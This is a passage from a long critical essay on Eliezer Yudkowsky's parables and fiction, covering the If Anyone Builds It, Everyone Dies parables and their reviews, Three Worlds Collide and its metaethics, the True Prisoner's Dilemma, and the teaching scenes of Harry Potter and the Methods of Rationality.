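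Bostrom had used the form before, in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005). In the fable, a kingdom sends thousands of people a day to be eaten by a dragon, and its people have persuaded themselves that this is natural and even good. The dragon stands for ageing, and the moral is nearly the opposite of the one in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*.

Birds appear again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue to a general audience that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Most of its chapters start with a parable. *Book review*, a post on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, describes one about the Correct-Nest aliens, bird-like creatures who care deeply about how many stones are in their nests. The numbers they consider right are all prime, so they think a nest with nine stones is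 wrong, though a human would see it as just a nest. Yudkowsky had used prime numbers the same way in "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps". The parable illustrates the orthogonality thesis and is meant to help readers see their own values from outside.

Like the thesis, the story is a weaker guide to what a real AI will want. The birds' taste developed without human influence, whereas people train AIs on human writing and then correct their behaviour. A closer parallel would be a chick from another species that the birds hatch and train on nests they have marked right or wrong. If they show it nests of three, five and seven stones, it might learn to like prime numbers or odd numbers, and the birds couldn't tell which until they gave it a nest of nine. They could then add that nest to the lessons. The dispute over real AI training is about how many such cases remain after the trainers have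 added all those they can think of.

### The warning against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky wrote the best-known warning against this way of arguing and published it about a month before the Outcome Pump. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, dates the essay to 16 October 2007. According to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he had used the phrase in a 2003 talk.

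*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* begins with people who hear about advanced AI and immediately mention *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat the films as historical cases, even though they don't believe the films are true. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the medical condition of a fictional person.

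His main objection is that a story follows a single line of events and can't express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a hero who creeps through a spaceship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A detailed future is also only one of an enormous number of possible futures. If picking it out takes 100 bits of information, the question "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" is worth asking only after roughly 98 bits of evidence have raised the chance to about one in four. Somebody who asks it has skipped that evidence. Once people have a film in mind, they start from its questions, such as who would win the war, and stop looking for other possibilities.

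A parable can support a modest claim. One imaginary case is enough to show that something is conceivable, or that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, from late 2025, does the second. Mr. Humman, a middling player in a small-town chess club, believes that above a certain level players have different strengths and nobody is really better. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, loses without understanding how, and proposes that they play as a team. He later uses the same reasoning to argue that nothing could be more intelligent than a human. A young woman named Tessa tells him that this reasoning would also prove that he is no cleverer than a squirrel.

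That refutes the argument whether or not Mr. Humman is real, but it doesn't show how large an advantage superior intelligence would give in the real world. The chess master gives the reason when telling Mr. Humman that one player can be simply better because chess is so much smaller than the Earth. Outside chess, a clever plan can fail for lack of information, or because an experiment takes a year.

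The Outcome Pump also passes if the conclusion is that getting what you asked for doesn't guarantee getting what you wanted. But "No wish is safe" is a claim about what usually happens, and no number of invented disasters can establish it. The apple example is also a claim about real minds, but Yudkowsky steps outside the story to argue for it. He also says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, on the related claim that no mind will come close to using its data perfectly. The warning requires him to speak directly like this, because a character can't state odds on the author's behalf.

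"On Fleshling Safety", the other long dialogue of late 2025, caused an argument about this. Two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, debate whether the "fleshlings" on a distant planet will naturally turn out obedient. Trapaucius is confident they will, while Klurl thinks obedience is one narrow possibility among a great many. The fleshlings are humans, and Klurl's examples of what they might do keep coming true. Some readers called this cheating, because Klurl has no way of knowing such things and his lucky guesses make his position look stronger than his reasons do. Others answered that he says only that Trapaucius shouldn't rule the examples out. The defenders are right about the logic, but readers may well remember that Klurl was repeatedly right and Trapaucius wrong better than they remember the careful wording.

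The warning's point about attention applies even to a modest parable. Someone who has just read about the gas main will think of explosions the next time they hear about an AI and its goals, and explosions may be the wrong thing to think about.

### Reviews of the 2025 parables

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagreed about whether its parables explained the argument or substituted for one. *Book review* found them fun to read, credited them with much of the book's popularity, and said they gave the arguments emotional appeal. Transformer's *Book Review* thought they often conveyed the point but were needlessly self-referential, citing one that opens by assuring readers that nothing like this ever happened, "it being just a parable". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* traced the "Just So Story" at the start of each chapter to Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and found the argument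 urgent but not well developed. Collier's *More Was Possible* judged the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work, but less coherent and full of examples that "don't quite make sense".

The harshest criticism came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They said the book's title had led them to expect plenty of evidence, but they found vague theory illustrated by long parables and analogies. They have an interest in the matter, since they run an AI company and begin by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. Their complaint is still partly fair. There is no superintelligence to study, so both sides have to reason from other cases, but a parable doesn't show what observation would count against it. Lawfare made a similar point more gently, praising the prose but listing questions the book left unsettled: how hard alignment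 is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Transformer's reviewer also directly challenged the book's analogy between humanity's position under a superintelligence and that of animals under humans. He thought the book didn't convincingly explain why people keep monkeys around. This is the right kind of objection, though monkeys are a mixed example. People protect some of them, but have pushed many species towards extinction just by clearing forests.

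*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the book's style against the Transformer reviewer, who found its sentences tortuous. Its author likes Yudkowsky's fiction and is often annoyed by what he and Soares write about AI, but enjoyed this book and found the audiobook narrator's rendering of the parables hilarious. The post still records a "big disagreement" with the claim that building such an AI would kill everyone, so the parables entertained its author without persuading them of the book's conclusion.

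In *Book Review*, under the subtitle "The cause of AI safety deserves better than this", Miller (2025) replied with a parable of his own, about an adventurer who finds a sealed brass vessel in a desert ruin. He later reposted the review, having partly changed his mind about whether AIs can have goals, but not about the book's prose. He had come across an experiment in which language models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time, but only 3% after being told that positive judgments would lead to "punishment". He took this as a sign that the models act on the consequences they expect, which he called a gesture toward having a goal.

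## Three Worlds Collide and the problem of alien values (2009)

*Three Worlds Collide* is an eight-part novella that Yudkowsky began publishing on Overcoming Bias on 30 January 2009. Three species with incompatible values meet in one star system and, unlike the birds who count the stones in their nests, have to decide what to do about others who want something different. Yudkowsky wrote it to illustrate some points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

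### Three ships at a nova

The story takes place in a future where AI never worked, but people live for centuries and travel between stars through wormholes called starlines. A research ship, the *Impossible Possible World*, goes to look at a nova and finds an alien ship that came for the same reason. Lord Akon commands the human crew. His adviser is the Ship's Confessor, a hooded guardian of sanity. The Confessor has sworn never to lead and carries a stun gun in case somebody aboard loses their mind.

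The aliens send over a large part of their archives, which an old translation program roughly translates. The records show crystalline creatures chasing their own young across sharp rocks and eating them. A parent may have a hundred children, and only one in a hundred survives. The children are about as mature as human preteens, and they talk, protest and scream. Their brains resist digestion, so each takes about a month to die. The parents love them, and regard overcoming that love as the noblest thing anyone can do.

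The crew's psychologist works out how this could have evolved. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time, as fish do, but took up farming early and raised the young in shared tribal pens. No parent gained by having fewer children, but the tribe did better if it ate most of the young, so it punished any parent who hid one. Honour, friendship and loyalty later grew out of the emotions that enforced this rule. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means eating children, and "wrong" has the same symbol as "mercy".

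Two of the crew want to destroy the alien ship and come back with an army. Another asks what humans would do with the rescued children once those children grew up and wanted to eat their own. The Babyeaters send a long treatise urging humans to eat their children too. One of its arguments is that harsher selection would make humanity evolve faster. The Lord Pilot asks whether the Babyeaters have ever tried having thousands of children instead of hundreds, which would speed up evolution further. They easily could but haven't, so evolution is evidently not their real reason.

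Then a third ship arrives. Its crew, the Superhappies, store thoughts and genes in the same medium, so they communicate by having sex and feel one another's emotions directly. They have abolished their own suffering. When they learn about the Babyeater children, nearly all of them collapse in distress, and an emergency officer called the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu takes command. The human crew estimates that Superhappies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as people. The Superhappy ship grows by 2% an hour, doubling in size every 35 hours.

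The Lady 3rd tells Akon that human pain hurts her people too, and asks him to end it. He replies that humans chose to keep it. She answers that human children did not choose it, and that when they are hurt "they only call for it to stop". The human crew had just used the same argument about the Babyeaters' young. The Superhappies think any amount of suffering justifies interference, so the objection that a broken finger is much less serious than being digested for a month would not answer their argument.

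### The price of a merger

The Lady 3rd proposes to combine the values of all three species and to compensate each for what it loses.

| Species | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who flee, scream and object by instinct but only become conscious if they survive the hunt |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Extra infants, most of whom they eat before they become conscious; the Superhappies' version of love |
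| Superhappies | Their preference for simple pleasures, provided that their total pleasure hardly falls | Extra infants, most of whom they eat before they become conscious; art that humans enjoy; a sense of humour, but without lying |

Akon finds this remarkably fair. He thinks the Superhappies would have offered the same terms if they had been the weaker side, and he admits that his own crew never thought of compensating the Babyeaters.

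One reader pointed out a difficulty. The Superhappies wrote the offer themselves, expected the Babyeaters to refuse it, and planned to impose it by force. If the payment were adequate, the Babyeaters ought to be willing to accept it. (How to divide the gains from a bargain, and what to do about threats, became a large subject of Yudkowsky's later serial *Project Lawful*.)

The payment also copies only the outward form of what the Babyeaters value. They admire parents who sacrifice a child whom they love and who understands what is happening. If the infant has no awareness and runs on an instinct somebody else designed, the Babyeaters still get a chase, but no parent makes that sacrifice. Yudkowsky's own arguments about complexity of value predict this kind of mistake.

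The Superhappies also have an easier way to relieve their own distress. The Lady 3rd says that if they ever met a species they couldn't repair, they would edit their empathy so that the pain of others still made them want to help but no longer hurt them. They could do that now, so their sympathetic pain is a weak reason for rebuilding humanity, and their case has to rest on the welfare of human children.

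### Two endings

Before Akon answers, the Ship's Engineer discovers that one physical constant in the Babyeaters' archive is ten billion times larger than the value in human textbooks. He tests it, and the Babyeaters are right. Human physicists had hidden the true value because it implies that any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star explode.

Starlines disappear when their stars are destroyed, so the crew could keep the Superhappies away from humanity by destroying the system they are in, at the cost of their own lives. They are ready to do it until Akon reminds them that this would also cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying. He accepts the deal. The Lady 3rd asks whether humanity is allied with the Babyeater ship. Akon says no without thinking, and she destroys the ship. The Pilot lunges forward, the Confessor draws his stun gun, and the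 story splits into two endings.

In "Normal Ending: Last Tears", Akon's promise stands. The Superhappies deal with the Babyeaters first and reach Earth a few weeks later. By then a quarter of Akon's crew have killed themselves, the proportion on Earth is probably higher, and many parents have killed their children. Akon is also afraid of changing, but he can't see how death would be a smaller change. He steps into an alien capsule, cries for the last time, and lives happily ever after.

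In "True Ending: Sacrificial Fire", the Confessor stuns Akon, whom he admits was sane, because Akon would have kept his word. The Confessor takes command and returns to Huygens, a colony of fifteen billion people that lies between the aliens and Earth. Blowing up its star takes three hours and forty-one minutes, too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. When the colony's president demands nine hours, her own Confessor stuns her. Nearly everyone in the system dies, including the crew. The rest of humanity keeps its values and its pain. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeater children because the star where the ships met is intact.

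### What "right" refers to

Midway through the story, Akon asks the Confessor whether humanity was wrong to keep pain. The Confessor says the aliens are no evidence either way: "They are not asking the same question we are". Yudkowsky had worked out this reply the previous summer in a series of posts that included the parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008).

The Pebblesorters care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. They approve of heaps of 23 and 29. A great leader once built a heap of 91, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against it. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. Readers can see that a heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime, but the Pebblesorters can't. The heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because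 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

The Pebblesorters are about to build an AI. A few philosophers, the Heap Relativists, warn that it might prefer heaps of 8. Everyone else finds this absurd because they think a mind that stupid couldn't be a threat, which overlooks the orthogonality thesis. One commenter objected that an AI told to build "correct" heaps would work out that the Pebblesorters meant primes. It probably would, but its builders would also have to make it care about what they meant, and they are combining algorithms at random and assuming that intelligence alone will give it the right goals.

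Yudkowsky thinks human moral words work in much the same way. "Right" names a standard much longer than primality, which takes in happiness, freedom, fairness and a great deal else, as people would apply them after more thought. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A Pebblesorter who asks whether a heap is correct is really asking whether its number is prime.
2. A creature that builds heaps of 8 need not believe that 8 is prime. It is aiming at something else.
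3. A human who asks whether eating children is right is asking about the human standard, while a Babyeater using its own word is asking about the Babyeater standard.
4. Both can therefore answer their own questions correctly. They have no fact to disagree about, though they may still have to fight.

The human standard doesn't change when people's desires do. If a drug made everyone enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong, just as 9 would still be divisible by 3 if everyone started calling it prime. On this theory, the people in the Normal Ending will start asking a different question rather than discover that the Superhappies were right.

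### The charge of relativism

A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* thought it seemed to imply that relativists were right, since there is obviously no right way to sort pebbles. Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a person or culture, and Yudkowsky's theory can sound like the same view with species in place of cultures.

Yudkowsky answers that a relativist lets the truth of "eating children is wrong" vary with the speaker, while he holds that the sentence is true whoever says it. On his account, a Babyeater who learned English properly could agree that it was true and still eat a child. Someone who asks which of the two standards is really right is using the English word "right", so the human standard settles the answer. A Babyeater asking in its own language would get the opposite answer, and Yudkowsky sees no neutral language in which to ask the question.

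This separates Yudkowsky from ordinary relativists, because it rules out saying that eating children is fine for the Babyeaters. But it won't satisfy someone who wants a reason to prefer the human standard that doesn't already assume that standard, and Yudkowsky thinks no such reason exists. Anyone who expected morality to have authority over every rational mind will feel that he is using the word for something that lacks that authority.

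The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related objection in the early 1990s. They imagined a Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "right" for a somewhat different standard from ours, and argued that if we met these people, we would think we disagreed with them about morality, not that we were using the same word for different subjects. The Babyeaters also think they disagree with humans about morality, since they wrote a treatise to change human minds. Yudkowsky can reply that the Babyeaters are mistaken, and that the translator has matched two words only because both guide action. That reply is coherent, but it means both species are badly wrong about what they are doing when they argue.

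The theory also needs humans to share one standard. Yudkowsky believes that human brains are similar enough for this, so when two people argue about morality, at least one of them is usually mistaken. His novella includes an awkward case for this view, in which the Confessor, who is more than five hundred years old, mentions that later generations legalised non-consensual sex and that people of his generation were so appalled that they nearly attempted a coup. Akon tries not to smile. If he and the Confessor share a standard, one of them is wrong about something very serious, and Yudkowsky never says which. If they don't, humans can differ from each other in the same way that they differ from Babyeaters.

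### Lives against paperclips

Two species may need to cooperate even when they have nothing to argue about. Akon refuses to fire on the Babyeaters because they haven't fired on him, and says that he never understood the prisoner's dilemma until that day. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

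The usual version is about two criminals. In "The True Prisoner's Dilemma" (September 2008), Yudkowsky argued that readers don't feel its full force because they sympathise with the other prisoner. He replaced that prisoner with a machine that cares only about paperclips, and made human lives the stake on the other side. The payoffs look like this:

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
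| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the machine does, humans save another billion people by defecting, and no human minds if the machine loses some paperclips. A decent person now has a strong moral reason to defect. But if the machine reasons the same way, both sides defect, and humans save one billion people instead of the two billion they would have saved if both had cooperated.

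Cooperation can still be the better choice if the players may meet again. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects, and that each round has a chance *q* of being followed by another. A human side that always cooperates expects to save 2 ÷ (1 − *q*) billion people, while one that defects at once expects to save 3 + *q* ÷ (1 − *q*) billion. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *q* is one half or more.

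It can also pay in a single round if the two choices are linked, for instance because each player can predict the other. If the machine makes the same choice as the humans with probability *p*, cooperating saves 2*p* billion people on average and defecting saves 3 − 2*p* billion, so cooperating is better when *p* is above three quarters. (Decision theorists disagree about whether such a link should count if your choice doesn't cause the other player's.)

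In the True Ending, neither condition holds. The humans break Akon's promise and then destroy the only route by which they could meet the Superhappies again. Yudkowsky explained to readers that the Superhappies don't see this coming because they are poor at modelling minds they can't have sex with, and because Akon meant what he told them, which would have defeated many ways of detecting a lie. The Confessor's plan works because his opponents are generous and easy to fool. A more suspicious species would have kept the ship, so the plan is a bad guide to dealing with aliens in general.

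The Superhappies have a doubtful record of cooperation themselves, since they destroyed a ship that had not fired on anyone. Yudkowsky explained that, from their standpoint, the Babyeaters had already defected by refusing the compromise. By that definition, anyone who rejects the stronger side's terms has defected.

### Readers who would have taken the deal

Peter Watts, a science fiction novelist known for his own strange aliens, recommended the story on his website while Yudkowsky was still publishing it. In *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009), he compared it to a 1950s first-contact story written by a Jonathan Swift who knew game theory. He also admired the aliens' biology. He urged people to catch up "before the genocide starts", so his praise covers the set-up and neither of the endings. One of his commenters complained that the real dilemma disappears when the Superhappies arrive, because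 they will rescue the children whatever humanity does. Their arrival does remove the original dilemma, but it also makes readers consider how it would feel to be rescued against their will.

The names of the endings come from visual novels, interactive stories that often have both a "normal" ending and a "true" one. Many readers preferred the Normal Ending, and Yudkowsky remarked that the Superhappies were so nice that some readers found themselves agreeing with them.

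Several readers thought that losing pain and eating infants who had never been conscious would be far less bad than fifteen billion deaths. One added that people change enormously between the ages of five and twenty-five without considering it death. Others considered the sacrifice a reckless gamble, since a species that expands so fast might find another route to humanity. Yudkowsky answered that the starline network has no relation to ordinary distance, so humans would almost certainly never meet the Superhappies again.

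A fan wiki makes a more interesting argument. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, the usual case against a life of pure pleasure fails here because the Superhappies have friends, make new things and explore the universe. They came to the nova out of curiosity and were delighted to find strangers there. They are nothing like the people lost to permanent pleasure in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. (*Friendship is Optimal* later gave an AI a similar part.)

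The best case for the True Ending is arithmetical. If the rest of humanity and its descendants will number fifteen trillion, then saving each of them from a loss worth a thousandth of a life balances the deaths at Huygens. Even a small loss would therefore justify the sacrifice, provided that future people count equally and that the change is a loss. Akon himself expects the altered humans to be less than human, but "not all that much less", with art, stories and love. Readers who doubt that the change is a loss have no reason to accept the sacrifice. Yudkowsky's metaethics doesn't give them one, because under it they should judge by their present values, which favour the deal.

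The remark about legalised non-consensual sex made the True Ending harder still to defend, because readers who couldn't accept such a law were supposed to want Akon's civilisation saved at the cost of fifteen billion lives. One reader said that a society which lets one person force his idea of fun on another can't complain when the Superhappies do the same to everyone. Another sided with the aliens partly because the humans had legalised rape. The passage seems intended to make the future as shocking to readers as the present would be to their ancestors. But the story includes no victim and doesn't explain how such a law could have become harmless. Akon just assumes that the old objection was prudery, and the Confessor says he could never make Akon understand.

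The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's January 2024 essay "Deep atheism and AI risk" links to the story's first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*. The essay is part of a series about how people should treat beings with other values, including AIs. By "deep atheism" he means distrust of both nature and bare intelligence as sources of goodness. The Babyeaters illustrate the idea well, since evolution made them clever, honest and peaceful but also gave them the winnowing.

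Elsewhere in the series, Carlsmith argues that humans should try to be a species that aliens wouldn't need to fear, rather than treat every mind with different values as an enemy. He looks to the habits that let people with different values live side by side, such as tolerance and respect for boundaries. The Babyeaters are a hard case for this approach, because respecting their boundaries would mean letting them go on eating their children.

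## What Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality teaches (2010–2015)

A year after *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky started a much longer story, this one openly meant to teach people to think. He published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) as a free serial from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. Its 122 chapters total more than 660,000 words and cover only Harry's first year at Hogwarts, the wizard school in J. K. Rowling's novels.

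Rowling's orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who dislike him, but in Yudkowsky's version the aunt has married an Oxford biochemist, and the couple raise Harry on science and science fiction. When he arrives at school aged eleven, he knows a good deal about experiments and cognitive biases and is far too sure of himself. In a note before the first chapter, Yudkowsky promises that readers can solve the mysteries and that all the science is real, but warns that not everything Harry does is "a lesson in wisdom".

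At Hogwarts, Harry makes friends with Hermione Granger, the best student in his year, and Draco Malfoy, whose father served the dark wizard Voldemort. The teacher Harry most admires, Professor Quirrell, turns out to be Voldemort in a stolen body. Quirrell frames Hermione for attempted murder and later arranges her death. He promises to bring her back if Harry helps him steal the Philosopher's Stone, which makes temporary magical changes permanent. He keeps the promise, then orders his followers, the Death Eaters, to kill Harry.

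### Three numbers on a train

When Harry meets Hermione on the school train, he sets her a puzzle. He has written a rule about triplets of numbers on a folded sheet of paper, and tells her that 2-4-6 fits it. She can ask about as many other triplets as she likes before she guesses the rule. She first guesses that the numbers go up by two. When Harry hints that the puzzle is harder than it looks, she asks two more questions and guesses that they go up in equal steps.

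| Hermione's triplet | Fits "up by two"? | Fits "equal steps up"? | Fits the real rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-6-8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10-12-14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1-3-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −3, −1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2-5-8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10-20-30 | No | Yes | Yes |

The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. The blog post *positive bias* (2014), from a blog about the science in HPMOR, reproduces Harry's explanation that people look for experiments that could confirm their guess and neglect those that could refute it. Hermione never got a "No", so "any three numbers" would have fitted her results equally well. Asking about 1-2-10 would have eliminated both her guesses.

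The puzzle comes from an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Six of his 29 students got the rule right at their first attempt, which agrees with Harry's figure of 20%. But Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha qualified the moral in 1987, pointing out that asking about triplets that fit your guess is a poor test only when the guess is narrower than the real rule. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", Hermione's 1-3-5 would have got a "No" straight away. The more general advice is to ask about a triplet that fits one of the possible rules but not another.

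This is still the best teaching scene of the three discussed here. Yudkowsky names the technique and tells the scene from Hermione's point of view as she fails to use it. A reader who guesses along with her will probably make the same mistake before learning what it is.

### A message from an hour later

The school lends Harry a Time-Turner, a device that takes him back an hour, because he has a sleep disorder. He can't change the past with it, since whatever he does there has already happened. In HPMOR's *Chapter 17*, he tries to use this restriction to factor a number. A classmate multiplies two three-digit primes and tells him only the product, 181,429. Harry then finds a folded paper from his future self. He plans to read it, write a reply, and take the reply back in time so that it becomes the paper he found.

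| What Harry finds on the paper | What he plans to write |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 101 × 101 |
| Two numbers whose product is 181,429 | The same two numbers |
| 997 × 997 | Nothing |
| Any other pair | The next pair, adding 2 to the right-hand number, or adding 2 to the left-hand one and restarting the right at 101 |

Suppose Harry finds 101 × 101. He would then write 101 × 103, so the message he sent would differ from the one he received, which can't happen. The message has to be one that his plan tells him to send back unchanged. Among the 201,601 pairs of odd numbers from 101 to 997, only 397 × 457, in either order, meets this condition, so Harry would have the answer without searching for it. The trick would work for any problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, including passwords and combination locks.

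Instead, he finds the words "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" in shaky handwriting. He copies them, in equally shaky handwriting, and decides not to experiment with time again until he is at least fifteen.

Harry's plan covered only blank paper and pairs of numbers. For any other message, *f* is whatever Harry does when he reads it, and he copies a terrifying message. The warning is therefore as consistent as the right answer. The experiment fails in the same way as the wish in the Outcome Pump story, because Harry gets a history that meets his condition but is not the one he had in mind. He could resolve to write 101 × 101 after any unexpected message, but a history in which no paper arrives because an accident stops him from ever sending one would also be consistent.

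One part of the method is sound. Harry tries a grand idea on a small problem whose answer he can check. (It is a very small problem. He owns a list of primes, and 397 is the 53rd with three digits, so 53 divisions would have done it.)

That same afternoon Harry uses the Time-Turner again, to recover a classmate's stolen glass ball and stop a fight. Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, tells him he could have challenged the thief to a wrestling match. Harry, who had considered only contests he could win, starts to object that he would have lost, then realizes that losing would have ended the fight just as well.

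### A patch of metal on an eraser

In *Chapter 28* of HPMOR, Yudkowsky uses a third experiment to teach reductionism, the view that large things are nothing more than their parts, which follow simple laws. Every wizard believes that Transfiguration, magic that temporarily turns one object into another, works only on whole objects.

Harry and Hermione have been doing research for almost a month, mostly without success. They have failed to make a pill for Alzheimer's disease, and Harry has secretly failed to make a tiny factory that could build things atom by atom. Hermione says that children can't discover what adults have missed. Harry, stung, lists the limits on magic that he knows of, marks those that make least sense scientifically, and puts first the ones that a wizard without science would never question. He fails to turn air into a paperclip. Then he tries to turn one spot on a rubber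 eraser into steel, and changes how he thinks about the eraser each time he fails:

1. It is a collection of atoms, and a patch of it is an equally good collection.
2. The solid eraser he sees is a picture in his brain, and the real one is somewhere else.
3. "Eraser" and "molecule" are levels in his own model of the world, while reality has just one level.
4. Atoms are a simplification too, and in quantum mechanics the eraser is only a factor in a much larger mathematical object.
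5. Time isn't fundamental either, so the wand enforces a relation between separate past and future realities.

The fifth thought works, and a patch of the eraser turns to metal. This is an odd end to the lesson, because "timeless physics" is a speculative proposal that many physicists reject, while the first three thoughts are widely accepted among scientists. HPMOR rewards Harry for believing it wholeheartedly. In the real world, holding the right view of an object doesn't give anyone power over it. Reductionism helps more indirectly. For instance, chemists who stopped treating living matter as a special kind of substance went on to make its compounds in the laboratory.

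The chapter also contains evidence against Harry's theory. Hermione can't Transfigure anything unless she knows what it is called. If a wand acts on particles that belong to no particular object, a human name for the object shouldn't matter. This annoys Harry and he moves on, although he had told Hermione on the train to look for this kind of awkward result.

The safety lesson in the chapter is more convincing. Earlier that day, at Harry's suggestion, Hermione had turned a thread into carbon nanotubes, fibres strong enough to hold up a hundred kilograms. When she asked whether they were safe, he told her they were much like pencil lead. At lunch she remembers that students must never Transfigure anything into a gas or into something a person might eat, and realises that loose fibres could be just as bad if they got into someone's body. She runs back, orders him out and cancels the spell.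 When Harry later shows partial Transfiguration to McGonagall and the headmaster, Dumbledore, neither can think of a reason it would be dangerous. They still seal him in a shell with its own air supply and prepare to throw the metal ball he is working on out of a skylight.

### The risks of AI without an AI

No AI has a part in this plot, but several of Yudkowsky's ideas about AI do. The most direct is a magic mirror. In Rowling's novel, its inscription, read backwards, is "I show not your face but your heart's desire". In HPMOR's *Chapter 109*, the last words are "your coherent extrapolated volition". This is Yudkowsky's name for a goal he proposed in 2004 for a powerful AI. The AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act only where those improved wishes agree. Harry reads the runes aloud and has no idea what they mean. (One fan remarked that the whole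 readership had just looked the phrase up.)

Quirrell tells Harry a legend about the Mirror that is a barely disguised account of how Yudkowsky saw his own institute. Some people in Atlantis foresaw the end of their world and tried to build a device that could grant wishes with unlimited magic. Making it grant wishes without causing a catastrophe was "the vastly harder task". Their neighbours praised the project but turned to things they considered more important, and the device was still far from complete when Atlantis perished.

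The Mirror has three safeguards that make sense as features of a safe AI. It shows people an illusion of a fulfilled wish instead of fulfilling it. It must apply the same rule to everyone, so its makers can't reserve it for themselves. And it responds only to states of mind that people reach through their own choices, so bringing a brainwashed helper doesn't work. Quirrell gets around the last safeguard, at Harry's suggestion, by using a spell to make himself believe he is Dumbledore. This gets him the Stone, though it also brings the real Dumbledore.

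The trick should fail by the standard in the inscription, because a Quirrell who knew more would know that he wasn't Dumbledore. A device that extrapolated his wishes would start by removing that false belief. Dumbledore's rule for releasing the Stone evidently tests only what the person in front of the Mirror believes at that moment. The scene is a better argument for extrapolating people's wishes than for the Mirror as Dumbledore set it up, but it doesn't show how anyone could do the extrapolation, or how much of the result different people would agree on.

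Harry is the closest thing to an AI in HPMOR. Prophecies have connected him with the end of the world and with tearing apart the stars. Voldemort reads them as a reason to kill Harry, and Dumbledore as a reason to stake the world's future on him. Both readings are possible, since a flourishing civilisation might one day take stars apart for their material. But the prophecies give both men reliable knowledge of which agent is dangerous, which nobody who worries about AI has.

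Before ordering the murder, Voldemort forces Harry to swear an Unbreakable Vow. Harry must not do anything that would destroy the world, and must take no chances about it. If he cannot avoid destruction, he may choose a lesser one over a greater one. If he comes to believe that the Vow itself would lead to the world's destruction, he may act on that belief only if he confides honestly in a friend and the friend agrees.

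This vow is a better rule than the First Law in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. It concerns only Harry's own acts, so it doesn't oblige him to take control of everyone else's. It gives another person a say when his own judgment is least reliable. Voldemort also imposes it while he is still stronger than Harry, and he doesn't rely on it alone. Like the First Law, though, it has the fault of setting no level below which a risk stops counting. Taken literally, "no chances" would forbid Harry to do almost anything. The vow works only because the magic holds him to his own understanding of the words, and nobody knows how to build that into a machine.

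Harry's main aim is to end death. Wizards drive off Dementors, the monsters that guard their prison, with a charm powered by a happy memory. Harry realises that Dementors are shadows of death, and destroys one by refusing to accept death as part of the natural order. He ends the book planning to use the Stone to make everyone young and healthy. Caroline, who brought death back in Williams's novel, would have strongly opposed this plan. But Voldemort has good reason to bind the boy who wants to save everybody, which makes the moral more complicated than that of Bostrom's dragon fable.

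### The final exam

Yudkowsky stopped the story at the end of chapter 113 and gave his readers sixty hours to save Harry. If nobody posted a workable escape by one minute past midnight, Pacific time, on 3 March 2015, they would get "a shorter and sadder" ending. The conditions were strict:

- Harry is naked, has only his wand, and faces 36 Death Eaters and Voldemort.
- Nobody is coming to help him.
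- He can use only the abilities he has already shown, within the limits already stated.
- No argument will turn Voldemort good.
- The Death Eaters will fire if Harry raises his wand or speaks in anything but Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie.

A solution only had to let Harry avoid immediate death. Yudkowsky reminded readers that they had hours to think while Harry had a minute, and told them to hold off on proposing solutions. In this technique from his essays, a group discusses a problem before anyone suggests an answer, because people tend to stop thinking once they have an answer to defend.

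Readers sent in a huge number of solutions, and the story got its longer ending. In it, Harry keeps Voldemort listening by offering him secrets in Parseltongue. Meanwhile, Harry uses partial Transfiguration to make a thread from his wand, too fine to see, and loops it round the Death Eaters' necks. Shortening the thread kills them all and disables Voldemort. Harry then wipes Voldemort's memory and turns him into a jewel, which Harry wears in a ring.

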